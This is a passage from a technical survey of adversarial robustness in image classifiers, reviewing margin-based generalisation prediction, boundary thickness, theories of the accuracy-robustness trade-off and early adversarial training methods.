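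It also helps to follow the same test images throughout and to record separately those the network labels correctly at every checkpoint. Otherwise the average mixes changes in the margins with changes in which images the network gets right. Repeating the run from different random starting weights is worthwhile because robustness can fluctuate late in training. Humayun and colleagues saw it rise and fall periodically in one MNIST network, so the score at the final step may depend partly on when the run stopped.

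## Robustness compared across many trained models

Even if the margin shrinks during a single run, a developer could still use it to rank finished networks without a test set, provided that networks with larger margins reliably did better on new images. Researchers have checked this on hundreds of networks at a time, usually by trying to predict the generalisation gap, which is the error rate on new images minus the error rate on the training images. A network that mislabels 1% of its training images and 12% of new ones has a gap of 11 percentage points. A poor classifier can also have a small gap, since error rates of 40% on training images and 41% on new ones differ by only one point.

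### Predicting the gap from margins

In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) trained 216 convolutional networks and 216 residual networks on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100. They varied settings such as width, weight decay and data augmentation, so that the generalization gap among the convolutional networks ranged from 1 to 35 points.

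They estimated margins on correctly labelled training images with the linear formula that DeepFool uses, but applied it only once. They also measured margins inside the network. A hidden layer turns an image into a list of values h, and the later layers act as a classifier on that list. The distance from h to the boundary is roughly

$$d(h) = \frac{z_y(h) - z_j(h)}{\|\nabla_h z_y(h) - \nabla_h z_j(h)\|_2},$$

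where z_y is the score of the right class and z_j that of its closest rival. This hidden margin has no natural unit. Doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every label unchanged but doubles the distance in between. Jiang and colleagues therefore divided each margin by the overall spread of that layer's values.

They summarised the margins at each layer by five numbers (the three quartiles and two limits that exclude outliers). The input and three hidden layers gave 20 numbers per network. A linear regression on the logarithms of these numbers predicted the gap with an adjusted R² of 0.94, 0.87 and 0.97 for the three groups, where 1 is a perfect fit. On networks left out of the fitting, R² was 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96.

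This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that larger margins go with better generalisation. The regression can give any of its 20 inputs a negative coefficient, so it fits equally well if some margins shrink as networks improve. Jiang and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks that both fitted their training data almost perfectly but had test accuracies of 55.2% and 85.1%. The more accurate network had larger hidden margins and slightly smaller input margins. An older margin estimate that used only slopes at the input predicted the generalisation gap poorly, with an adjusted R² between 0.20 and 0.47. On held-out networks its R² was negative, which is worse than guessing the average gap.

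### The 2020 competition

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition at the NeurIPS conference in which entrants wrote code that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number. The organisers checked whether ranking networks by that number matched ranking them by generalisation gap, without using a regression. There were 550 networks in eight groups. Nearly all had close to perfect training accuracy, so ranking them by gap was practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy.

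The organisers worried about hidden third factors. Suppose the deeper networks in a group generalise better and also happen to have larger margins. The margin then predicts the gap, but only because it reveals the depth. The competition's score, conditional mutual information, therefore compares pairs of networks within subgroups that share settings such as depth or learning rate. For each pair it records which network has the larger gap (V_g) and which has the larger value of the proposed measure (V_μ). Within a subgroup k, the information that one ordering gives about the other is

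$$I_k = \sum_{V_g, V_\mu} p(V_g, V_\mu \mid k)\, \log \frac{p(V_g, V_\mu \mid k)}{p(V_g \mid k)\, p(V_\mu \mid k)},$$

and the score averages this over subgroups. A measure that only reveals depth gets zero once depth is fixed.

The winning entry, by Parth Natekar and Manik Sharma, combined a measure of how tightly a network's internal values cluster by class with the network's accuracy on blends of training images. It didn't use margins. It averaged 22.9 on the four groups that decided the result, where 100 is perfect. The same team's version of hidden margins averaged 13.9.

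Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, later tested input margins on the competition's networks. They averaged the margin over up to 5,000 training images per network and reported Kendall's rank correlation with test accuracy. Kendall's correlation is the share of network pairs that the average margin puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order.

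| Dataset and network type | Input margin | Hidden margin, first layer | Constrained margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| SVHN (house numbers), Network in Network | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Oxford Flowers, Network in Network | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
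| Oxford Pets, Network in Network | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 with augmentation, Network in Network | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

An average of 0.24 means that the input margin orders about 62% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. Results vary widely by dataset. The input margin is a useful guide on house numbers, but on flowers and clothing the networks with larger margins were slightly more often the worse ones. The more exact, iterative DeepFool ranked the networks less well than the single linear step, so imprecise distance estimates don't explain the poor rankings.

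Input margins predict generalization better when the networks differ in only one respect. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) found them predictive when only layer width varied. When depth, batch size and weight decay also vary, each may affect the margin and the test accuracy in its own way.

Other measures of generalisation have similar problems. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) evaluated 24 of them on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and found none that was reliable in every setting, although some had looked reliable when results were averaged.

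### Directions that real images don't use

Mouton and colleagues think input margins fail because the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction along which real images don't vary. For example, the pixels at the border of an MNIST digit are blank in every training image. A network may react strongly to changes in those pixels, which gives it a small margin, but its test accuracy doesn't suffer because no test image contains such changes.

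Their constrained margin allows only changes along the directions in which the training images vary most. They found these by principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variation in a dataset, and kept between three and eight per dataset. If the rows of P are those directions, the linear formula becomes

$$d_P(x) = \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{\|P\,(\nabla_x z_y(x) - \nabla_x z_j(x))\|_2}.$$

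Suppose an image has two pixels, and the second is always blank in real images. In network A, the correct class leads by a score of 10, and the slopes of that lead with respect to the two pixels are (4, 3), so the ordinary margin is 10/5 = 2. In network B, the lead is 25 and the slopes are (7, 24), so the margin is 25/25 = 1. If only the first pixel can change, the margins are 10/4 = 2.5 for A and 25/7, or about 3.6, for B. B is therefore easier to attack, but its label is more stable under the changes that occur in real images.

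The constrained margin had an average rank correlation of 0.66, and its average on the competition's own score was 27.0, higher than the winning entry's. When Mouton and colleagues measured the margin along directions of less and less variation, the correlation declined, and for one CIFAR-10 group it became negative. The measure was less reliable for CINIC-10 networks without batch normalisation, where the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.23, and networks of different depths sometimes followed separate trends.

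An attacker can change a blank pixel. The constrained margin predicts test accuracy better than the input margin does because it ignores most of the directions an attack can use, which also makes it a poor replacement for the input margin as a measure of adversarial robustness.

### Pixel distance and hidden distance

A network with a larger hidden margin than another can still have a smaller input margin, because the layers before the measurement stretch some changes and shrink others. Suppose one network has a hidden margin of 4, and its early layers can magnify a pixel change up to tenfold. Its input margin could then be as small as 0.4. Another network has a hidden margin of 2 but magnifies changes at most twofold, so its input margin is at least 1. The first network separates the classes more widely at the measured layer, which may help it on new images, but the second is harder to attack.

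Mouton repeated the regression of Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues on the competition's networks, using hidden margins and input margins separately. For the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, R² on held-out networks was 0.94 with hidden margins and 0.60 with input margins. Neither predicted the generalization gap well for pets or Fashion-MNIST, probably because test accuracy varied so little in those groups. The regression also needs many networks. In the smallest group, it used 20 numbers per network and was fitted to only 21 networks, and R² was about −2,200.

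Hidden margins depend on which layers are measured and how the margins are normalised, choices that input margins don't require. On CINIC-10 with batch normalisation, the first hidden layer gave a rank correlation of 0.80, but the average over all layers gave 0.27. When Mouton made a set of MNIST networks wider, their normalised hidden margins fell, but most of that decline disappeared when the margins were not normalised.

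### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, propose measuring how gradually a classifier changes its mind. They take an image x, labelled i by the network, and compute an adversarial example x′ with another label j. Along the straight line between them, the lead g of class i over class j, in probability, falls from positive to negative. Boundary thickness is the average length of the part of the line on which g lies between two chosen values, α and β:

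$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x - x'\|_2 \int_0^1 \mathbb{1}[\alpha < g(x_t) < \beta]\, dt\right],$$

where x_t moves from one end of the line to the other. With α = 0 and β = 0.75, as in their experiments, a line of length 1 that spends 30% of its way in that range adds 0.3 to the average. The ordinary margin is a special case, with β = 1 and x′ at the nearest point on the boundary.

On CIFAR-10, networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, had the thickest boundaries, followed by networks trained with weight decay and then those trained without it. Accuracy on images with 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, such as blur and noise, followed the same order for every architecture tested. When five features of adversarial training were varied, including the learning rate and when to stop, networks with thicker boundaries had a smaller robust generalisation gap (robust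 accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images). The margin didn't distinguish networks that overfitted more from those that overfitted less.

Part of this pattern may come from differences in confidence. For a linear classifier with two classes and these values of α and β, the thickness is about 1.95/‖w‖, or 0.39 if w has length 5. Multiplying w and the constant b by ten leaves every label and margin unchanged but reduces the thickness to 0.039. Weight decay and blended labels tend to make a network less confident, so they could thicken its boundary without moving it.

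### Correlation with general capability

A safety benchmark may also measure little more than a model's general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested many benchmarks for this in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They scored a set of models on general capability and on a safety benchmark, then computed Spearman's correlation, which compares the two rankings. For image classifiers, the capability score was accuracy on ImageNet.

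Ren and colleagues compared two measures of adversarial robustness in images with ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a fixed collection of natural photographs that are hard for classifiers, had a correlation of 97.9% with ImageNet accuracy, while robust accuracy under PGD attacks at 8/255 had a correlation of −41.8%. They conclude that ImageNet-A now measures general capability, while PGD robustness measures something distinct.

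The ImageNet-A result is convincing because the correlation is so close to 100% that the models' ordinary accuracy predicts their ranking almost exactly. A developer can raise the score by training a larger model, without working on safety specifically. Robustness may still matter, and a low score may be a good reason not to deploy a model, but the benchmark hardly helps to distinguish safety work from general improvement.

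The PGD figure is harder to interpret because it comes from a different set of models. Ren and colleagues computed the ImageNet-A correlation on classifiers with standard training and the PGD correlation on adversarially trained ones. Of the 64 models they list for PGD, 52 are versions of just four architectures, and these versions differ almost only in the perturbation budget used in training. A larger training budget usually raises robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, which can produce a negative correlation on its own. Suppose a small and a large architecture, each trained at three budgets, give these results:

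| Training budget | Small network, clean / robust | Large network, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| low | 70% / 5% | 76% / 10% |
| medium | 60% / 20% | 66% / 28% |
| high | 50% / 30% | 56% / 40% |

Across the six networks, Spearman's correlation between accuracy and robustness is −83%, but at every training budget the more accurate architecture is also more robust. The −41.8% figure may reflect the range of training budgets in the sample more than how robustness changes as classifiers become more capable. A different selection of networks could easily reverse the sign, since the classifier at the top of RobustBench is both more accurate and more robust than the easily verified network listed there.

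Taken at face value, the PGD result supports using robust accuracy as a separate safety measure, but not as a measure of training progress. If more robust classifiers are generally slightly less accurate, a developer can't conclude from a rise in robust accuracy that a network has become better at its task. A score that closely tracked accuracy would measure progress well but add little information about safety. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because random numbers would have one too.

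### Cause, and changes within one run

Even a strong correlation across networks wouldn't show that larger margins cause better generalisation. Mislabelled training images, for example, harm accuracy on new images, and Mouton found that they also shrink the margins of the correctly labelled images around them. Networks trained with different amounts of label noise could therefore show a strong correlation even if margins had no effect on generalisation. The competition's score controls only for the settings that the organisers recorded.

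A better test is to change the margin and see whether accuracy changes too. Mouton and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, who trained networks with a loss that enlarges margins at the input and in hidden layers. The margins grew, but test accuracy didn't improve significantly. *Position* (2025) suggests also checking how much a measure varies under modest changes in network size, optimiser or stopping time. These changes barely affect how well a network generalises, so a measure that varies widely under them probably doesn't capture the cause of good generalisation.

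A ranking of finished networks also doesn't predict what happens within one run. Suppose network A goes from 80% to 90% accuracy during training while its mean margin falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and network B goes from 85% to 95% while its margin falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Among the finished networks, the one with the larger margin is more accurate, but in both runs the margin fell as accuracy rose, as it did in the runs of Mickisch and colleagues. Boundary thickness has the same limitation. It dropped each time Yang and colleagues cut the learning rate, but they tested resistance to corruption only after the last epoch, so their results don't show whether the networks became less robust at those points.

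## Theory of how accuracy and robustness can diverge

Mickisch and colleagues saw margins shrink while accuracy rose, and Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues found a network that was more accurate than another but had slightly smaller input margins. Theorists have tried to explain such results using datasets simple enough to analyse exactly. They disagree about whether the cause is the data, the number of training examples, or the way gradient descent selects one of the many networks that fit them.

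### A dataset that forces a trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a dataset on which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers called features. The first feature is strong. It equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

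When d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has the same mean, 0.03y, but a standard deviation of 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

Suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. Shifting all the weak features against the label moves the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and accuracy drops to 0.13%. The same shift changes a strong feature value of 1 to 0.94, which is still positive, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

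No cleverer classifier can escape the conflict. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

which is 19δ for p = 0.95. A clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. The reason is that an attacked example can look exactly like an unaltered example of the other class. Take an example with label +1 and a strong feature of +1. Once the attacker has shifted its weak features, it looks like a member of class −1 whose strong feature came out wrong. The same happens with the classes swapped. Across both classes, examples with a wrong strong feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with an error rate of 1% can mislabel at most a fifth of them, so it can keep the right label on at most a fifth of the attacked examples that resemble them.

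The result holds only if the strong feature is imperfect. With p = 1, a classifier using only that feature would score 100% under both conditions. The budget must also be large compared with η. At ε = η/2, the average of the weak features would still be right 93% of the time under attack. The result also depends on the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the attacker shift all 10,000 features at once. Under an ℓ2 budget of 2, the ranking reverses, because the weak-feature classifier would keep about 84% accuracy and the strong-feature classifier would have none. More training data doesn't remove the conflict, which remains even when the classifier's designer knows the distribution exactly.

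*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack in this model doesn't produce proper adversarial examples, since the original label should still be correct after the change. An input with a strong feature of +1 and a weak-feature average of −0.03 is over three million times more likely to belong to class −1 than to class +1, so −1 is the best possible guess, which supports the objection. With photographs, a person can say that the altered panda is still a panda, but the model has no separate way to determine the right label.

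### Non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that real images contain something like the weak features. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker changes every image in the worst permitted way. Useful features that fail this second test are called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for predicting the label, so it does not favour ears or a tail over a faint texture that predicts equally well.

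Their main evidence is a relabelling experiment:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network label the image "cat".
3. Put the altered image, which still looks like a dog, into a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

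To a person, almost every label in the new training set looks wrong. Yet the second network learned a good deal from it that helped it recognise real cats, which would not have happened if the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
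| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.) The most striking result is the test accuracy of 43.7% in the last row, against 10% for guessing. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that relied on the visible dog shape would mislabel every real dog. The accuracy therefore means that the network learned from the faint patterns, even though the visible shapes were paired with the wrong labels.

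Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same values for both. A network trained in the ordinary way on the altered images had some robustness on the original test set. When they used an ordinary network to construct the images, the newly trained network had almost no robustness.

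The account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks that learn the same faint patterns will be vulnerable to the same changes. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images that had been altered to fool a single ResNet-50 and then relabelled. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned best from these images.

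Two objections narrow the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer between networks, and a new network can't learn to classify real images from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples are therefore just defects of one network. Gabriel Goh pointed out that the perturbations may also carry a little of the visible, robust signal, and showed that this leak alone gives some test accuracy when the new class is random. The leak is less likely to explain the fixed-class result, because there the original image's robust signal consistently points to the wrong class.

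The formal definition of a non-robust feature is also looser than the idea behind it, because in principle it includes the sum of a robust useful feature and a fragile useless one. Ilyas and colleagues reply that networks trained on relabelled images could not have generalised from such a mixture, so the experiment supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

### Real classes lie far apart

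If robust features are enough for perfect accuracy, a network can be both accurate and robust, even though it may learn non-robust features instead. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that this is true of real images. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Usual ε | Distance as a multiple of ε |
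|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three duplicate or very noisy images, and Restricted ImageNet has a few similar cases. In all four datasets, the smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class was even larger. Every distance is more than twice the usual ε, so perturbations of size ε cannot turn two images of different classes into the same image.

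If all members of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations smaller than r. Moving an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other. For CIFAR-10, where the separation is 0.212, r is 0.106, or about 27/255, which is more than three times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

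The dataset of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because its normal distributions are unbounded and its two classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues conclude that the trade-off isn't intrinsic to image classification.

Their measurements undermine the claim that class overlap forces a trade-off on these benchmarks, but they give less reason to expect that anyone can train the robust classifier. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference across thousands of pixel values, and two different photographs nearly always differ by more than 8/255 somewhere. Apart from near-duplicates, images with different labels would therefore stay separated even if the labels were shuffled at random and there was nothing to learn. The nearest-class classifier also requires knowing every possible member of each class. With only a training set, it may mistake a new photograph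 of a frog for a ship, because the photograph can be far from every ship and still be closer to one of them than to any frog in the set.

If the data don't make the loss of robustness unavoidable, the training must cause it. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues suggest that current methods either let the network's scores change too steeply near the images or fail to carry robustness over to new images. Both problems appear in their CIFAR-10 tests. Their measure of the steepest change within the perturbation budget was 426 for an ordinary network and 26 for an adversarially trained one. But under a ten-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was about 93% on training images and only 43.5% on test images.

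They then added dropout, which switches off random units during training to help a network generalise. With adversarial training on SVHN, dropout cut the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images from 25.7 to 6.5 points. It also raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose but robust accuracy fell slightly. The SVHN result shows that the network without dropout had not reached an unavoidable limit, though one could still exist at higher accuracies.

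### Robust learning needs more examples

The gap between training and test images could simply mean that the datasets are too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that this can happen in a simple case. Their two classes are clouds of points around opposite means in d dimensions. Each mean has length √d, so a typical feature has a mean of about +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The noise in each feature has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). A single training example is then enough for a clean accuracy of 99%. For robustness under ℓ∞, the number of examples must grow roughly as

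$$n \sim \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}.$$

Doubling the budget requires four times as many examples, and quadrupling the number of features requires twice as many. If there are substantially fewer examples than the formula requires, by a factor that includes log d, every learning method has an expected robust accuracy close to 50% or lower. The constants are unknown, so the formula cannot be used to estimate how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need.

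A linear classifier shows why robustness can require more training data than accuracy. In this example, images have d = 10,000 coordinates, each with mean +1 or −1 and noise of standard deviation σ = 4. The classifier's weights are a single training example multiplied by its label. On new images, the score favors the correct class by 10,000 on average, with a typical fluctuation of about 1,700, so errors are very rare. But the weights contain the noise from that training example. Its effects mostly cancel on an ordinary image but add up when an attacker chooses each change according to the sign of the corresponding weight. If the attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.5, the attack shifts the score by about 16,400, which is enough to change the label. Averaging 16 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 4 to 1 and the attacker's shift to about 5,800, which makes the classifier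 robust.

The number of examples needed for robustness depends on the data's distribution as well as its dimension. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need far more examples to be robust than to be accurate on clean data. But a classifier that first replaces each value with its sign undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs no more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white. Adding a similar thresholding step during training sharply reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness.

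Some of the extra data may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. Stability depends only on whether the prediction changes under attack, so a developer can improve it with unlabelled images. However, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that a larger training set can widen the gap in clean performance between robust and ordinary models. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) still stresses the amount of training data, and also holds that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

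### Implicit bias

Even with enough data, many networks can fit the same training set, and some are much more robust than others. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to produce some of these networks rather than others, even though the loss does not explicitly favor them.

For two-layer networks of the form

$$N(x) = \sum_j v_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot x + b_j),$$

theorists know a good deal about this tendency. The label is the sign of N(x). Once the network labels every training example correctly, training with the logistic loss keeps making the weights larger. Their direction settles towards a solution of

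$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i N(x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every } i,$$

where θ is the list of all the weights. In words, training looks for the smallest weights that give every example a lead of at least 1. It may end at a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum without being the true minimum. This is margin maximisation in parameter space. For a linear classifier with no added constant, it also gives the largest margin in pixel space, because the distance to the boundary is the lead divided by the length of the weights. For a network, the two can come apart.

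*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example that is easy to check. There are 10,000 training inputs with 10,000 features each. The i-th input has the value 100 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Half the inputs have label +1 and half have label −1. Both of the following networks assign one unit to each input, with an output weight equal to that input's label.

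- In the robust network, each unit has a weight of 0.02 on its own position and a constant of −1. It outputs 1 for its own input. For any other input, it receives −1 and stays off.
- In the fragile network, each unit has a weight of 0.01 and a constant of 0. It also outputs 1 for its own input, but for any other input it receives exactly 0, so the slightest push switches it on.

The fragile network has smaller weights, so it is better by the parameter-space criterion. An attacker can perturb a positive input by adding 0.04 in each of the 5,000 positions that belong to negative inputs. Every negative unit then outputs 0.0004, and together they subtract 2 from the score, which falls from 1 to −1. This perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 2.83, while the robust network keeps its label under any perturbation shorter than 50.

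Vardi and colleagues prove that training converges to fragile networks of this kind, whatever their width, whenever the training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another and each class contains a substantial share of them. The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, changes the predicted label of every training input on every network that training could converge to, which matches the transfer seen in practice. The theorem covers only training inputs and requires fewer inputs than features. In experiments on synthetic data with many more inputs than features, a small perturbation still changed the predicted labels of at least 92% of the inputs.

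Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to test data. Their examples form k clusters, each with one label, and the cluster centres are nearly at right angles to one another. Training produces a network that labels new examples accurately, whatever the network's width, but a perturbation whose length scales as √(d/k) changes its answers. A different network can classify the same data and withstand perturbations whose length scales as √d. It has one unit per cluster, so only one direction matters near any example. The trained network responds to all k directions, so an attacker can change its answer by pushing a little in each.

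The clusters show that a classifier can be fragile even when the classes don't overlap. If the clusters are tight, labelling each new example by its nearest training example would be both accurate and robust, much like the nearest-class classifier above, but the trained network is only accurate.

These theorems apply to ℓ2 perturbations of two-layer networks that are trained on two classes with infinitely small steps. Photographs don't form clusters at right angles, and most image classifiers have many more layers. The theorems also describe the limit of endless training. To approach it, Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, which almost no developer would do.

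### Predictions for a score during training

None of these papers predicts robustness epoch by epoch, but most have implications for how it changes during training. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a linear classifier starting from zero relies on the weak features after its first step. With logistic loss, that step gives each feature a weight proportional to its correlation with the label, which is 0.9 for the strong feature and 0.03 for each weak one. On average, the 10,000 weak features then contribute 9 towards the correct label, compared with 0.81 from the strong feature. Robust accuracy at ε = 2η should therefore be low from the start.

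A deep network may pick up faint patterns more gradually. Its margin would then shrink as its accuracy improved, which Mickisch and colleagues measured after the first epoch. The features account also fits the 0.0% robust accuracy of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench. It gives no reason to expect a late rise in robustness, though it doesn't rule one out at perturbation budgets too small to reverse the faint patterns.

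The separation between classes does not limit robust accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets, so it is compatible with almost any robust accuracy curve. The related claim that steep slopes lower robust accuracy is easier to test, because if it is true, limiting the slopes should raise robust accuracy. Walker and colleagues saw this increase under AutoAttack when they added a penalty on slopes.

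The sample-size result predicts that robust accuracy will stall on test images while it continues to rise on training images, because longer training adds no information about the classes. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that fitted its training images almost perfectly under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images. For ordinary training, Humayun and colleagues found that robustness appeared earlier with more training images, which is consistent with the theory. But they also reported that robust accuracy eventually almost equalled clean accuracy with no new data, which fits the theory poorly.

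Implicit bias has the clearest consequence for long runs. Once a network fits its training set, more training should leave it far less robust than the most robust network for the same data, and extra width shouldn't help. Walker and colleagues measured a decline over 9,000 epochs, which agrees with this. Papyan, Humayun and Fahradyan, each with colleagues, reported late gains, and Humayun's group also saw robustness emerge earlier in wider networks. These results conflict with the theory less than they seem to, because the theorems limit where the margin ends up, not whether it rises or falls on the way there. A very small margin can double and still be far below the best possible one, and the gains that survived AutoAttack were at tiny perturbation budgets.

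The more recent proofs by Walker and colleagues (2025) and Fahradyan and colleagues (2026) are closer to the measurements but hold only under certain conditions. They would help explain a late rise in the score if ordinary training reliably aligned a network's slopes with the image or produced very large activations. In Walker and colleagues' run with only weight decay, the alignment stayed low.

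## Experiments that train on adversarial examples

The theorems on implicit bias describe networks trained on unaltered images. A developer who wants a robust classifier can instead use adversarial training, in which an attack alters the training images while the network learns to give them their original labels. This training optimizes for the same quantity that a robustness score measures, so the score is a better guide to progress than in ordinary training. The score can still be badly misleading if the attack is too weak.

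### The early experiments

The first experiments, from 2013 to 2016, are now mostly of historical interest. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary digits, not security. They mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the MNIST training set and continually replaced part of the pool with new ones. A small network reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout. The gain appeared only when they altered the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the results. Each example required a slow L-BFGS search, which made the method impractical for larger networks.

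The fast gradient sign method made the examples cheap. Goodfellow and colleagues put them directly into the loss:

$$\tilde L(x) = \alpha L(x) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\big),$$

with α = 0.5, so that the original and the altered image counted equally. On MNIST, the clean error of a maxout network fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network, which had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training, averaged 0.78% with it. The error under attack at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 91%, so the computed direction of the change was essential.

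The 17.9% error rate probably understates the remaining vulnerability. The adversarially trained network had a higher error rate, 19.6%, on examples computed against the original network than on examples computed against itself, which is a sign of gradient masking.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet, using 50 machines to train one Inception v3 network. Half of each batch of 32 images was adversarial. They drew a new perturbation limit ε for every image, up to 16/255, because a network trained at one fixed ε resisted only that ε. Their attack took a single step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

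| Attack at ε = 16/255 | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| The same attack in many small steps | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Someone who tested only with the one-step attack would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. Kurakin and colleagues also trained on the many-step examples, but this did not help, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

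#### Label leaking

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" reports that a network trained and tested with the fast gradient sign method was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, an effect the paper calls label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to choose its direction, so the perturbation carries information about that label.

For example, with a two-class linear classifier, the attack subtracts ε·sign(w) from every image of the positive class and adds the same pattern to every image of the negative class. A network that learns to recognise the pattern can predict the label from it rather than from the object. Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect vanished with attacks that don't use the true label, and with iterative attacks, whose perturbations are more varied. They recommended against testing with any one-step method that uses the true label.

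*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation, reporting label leaking even when the attack had no access to the true labels. It attributes the leaking instead to the gradients at the clean and altered images, which at some small budgets had come to point in slightly opposite directions. A step meant to raise the loss could therefore lower it. Both mechanisms may operate, and either one makes a one-step score too high.

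### The min-max objective

The modern form of adversarial training dates from 2017. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, defined the goal before choosing an attack:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

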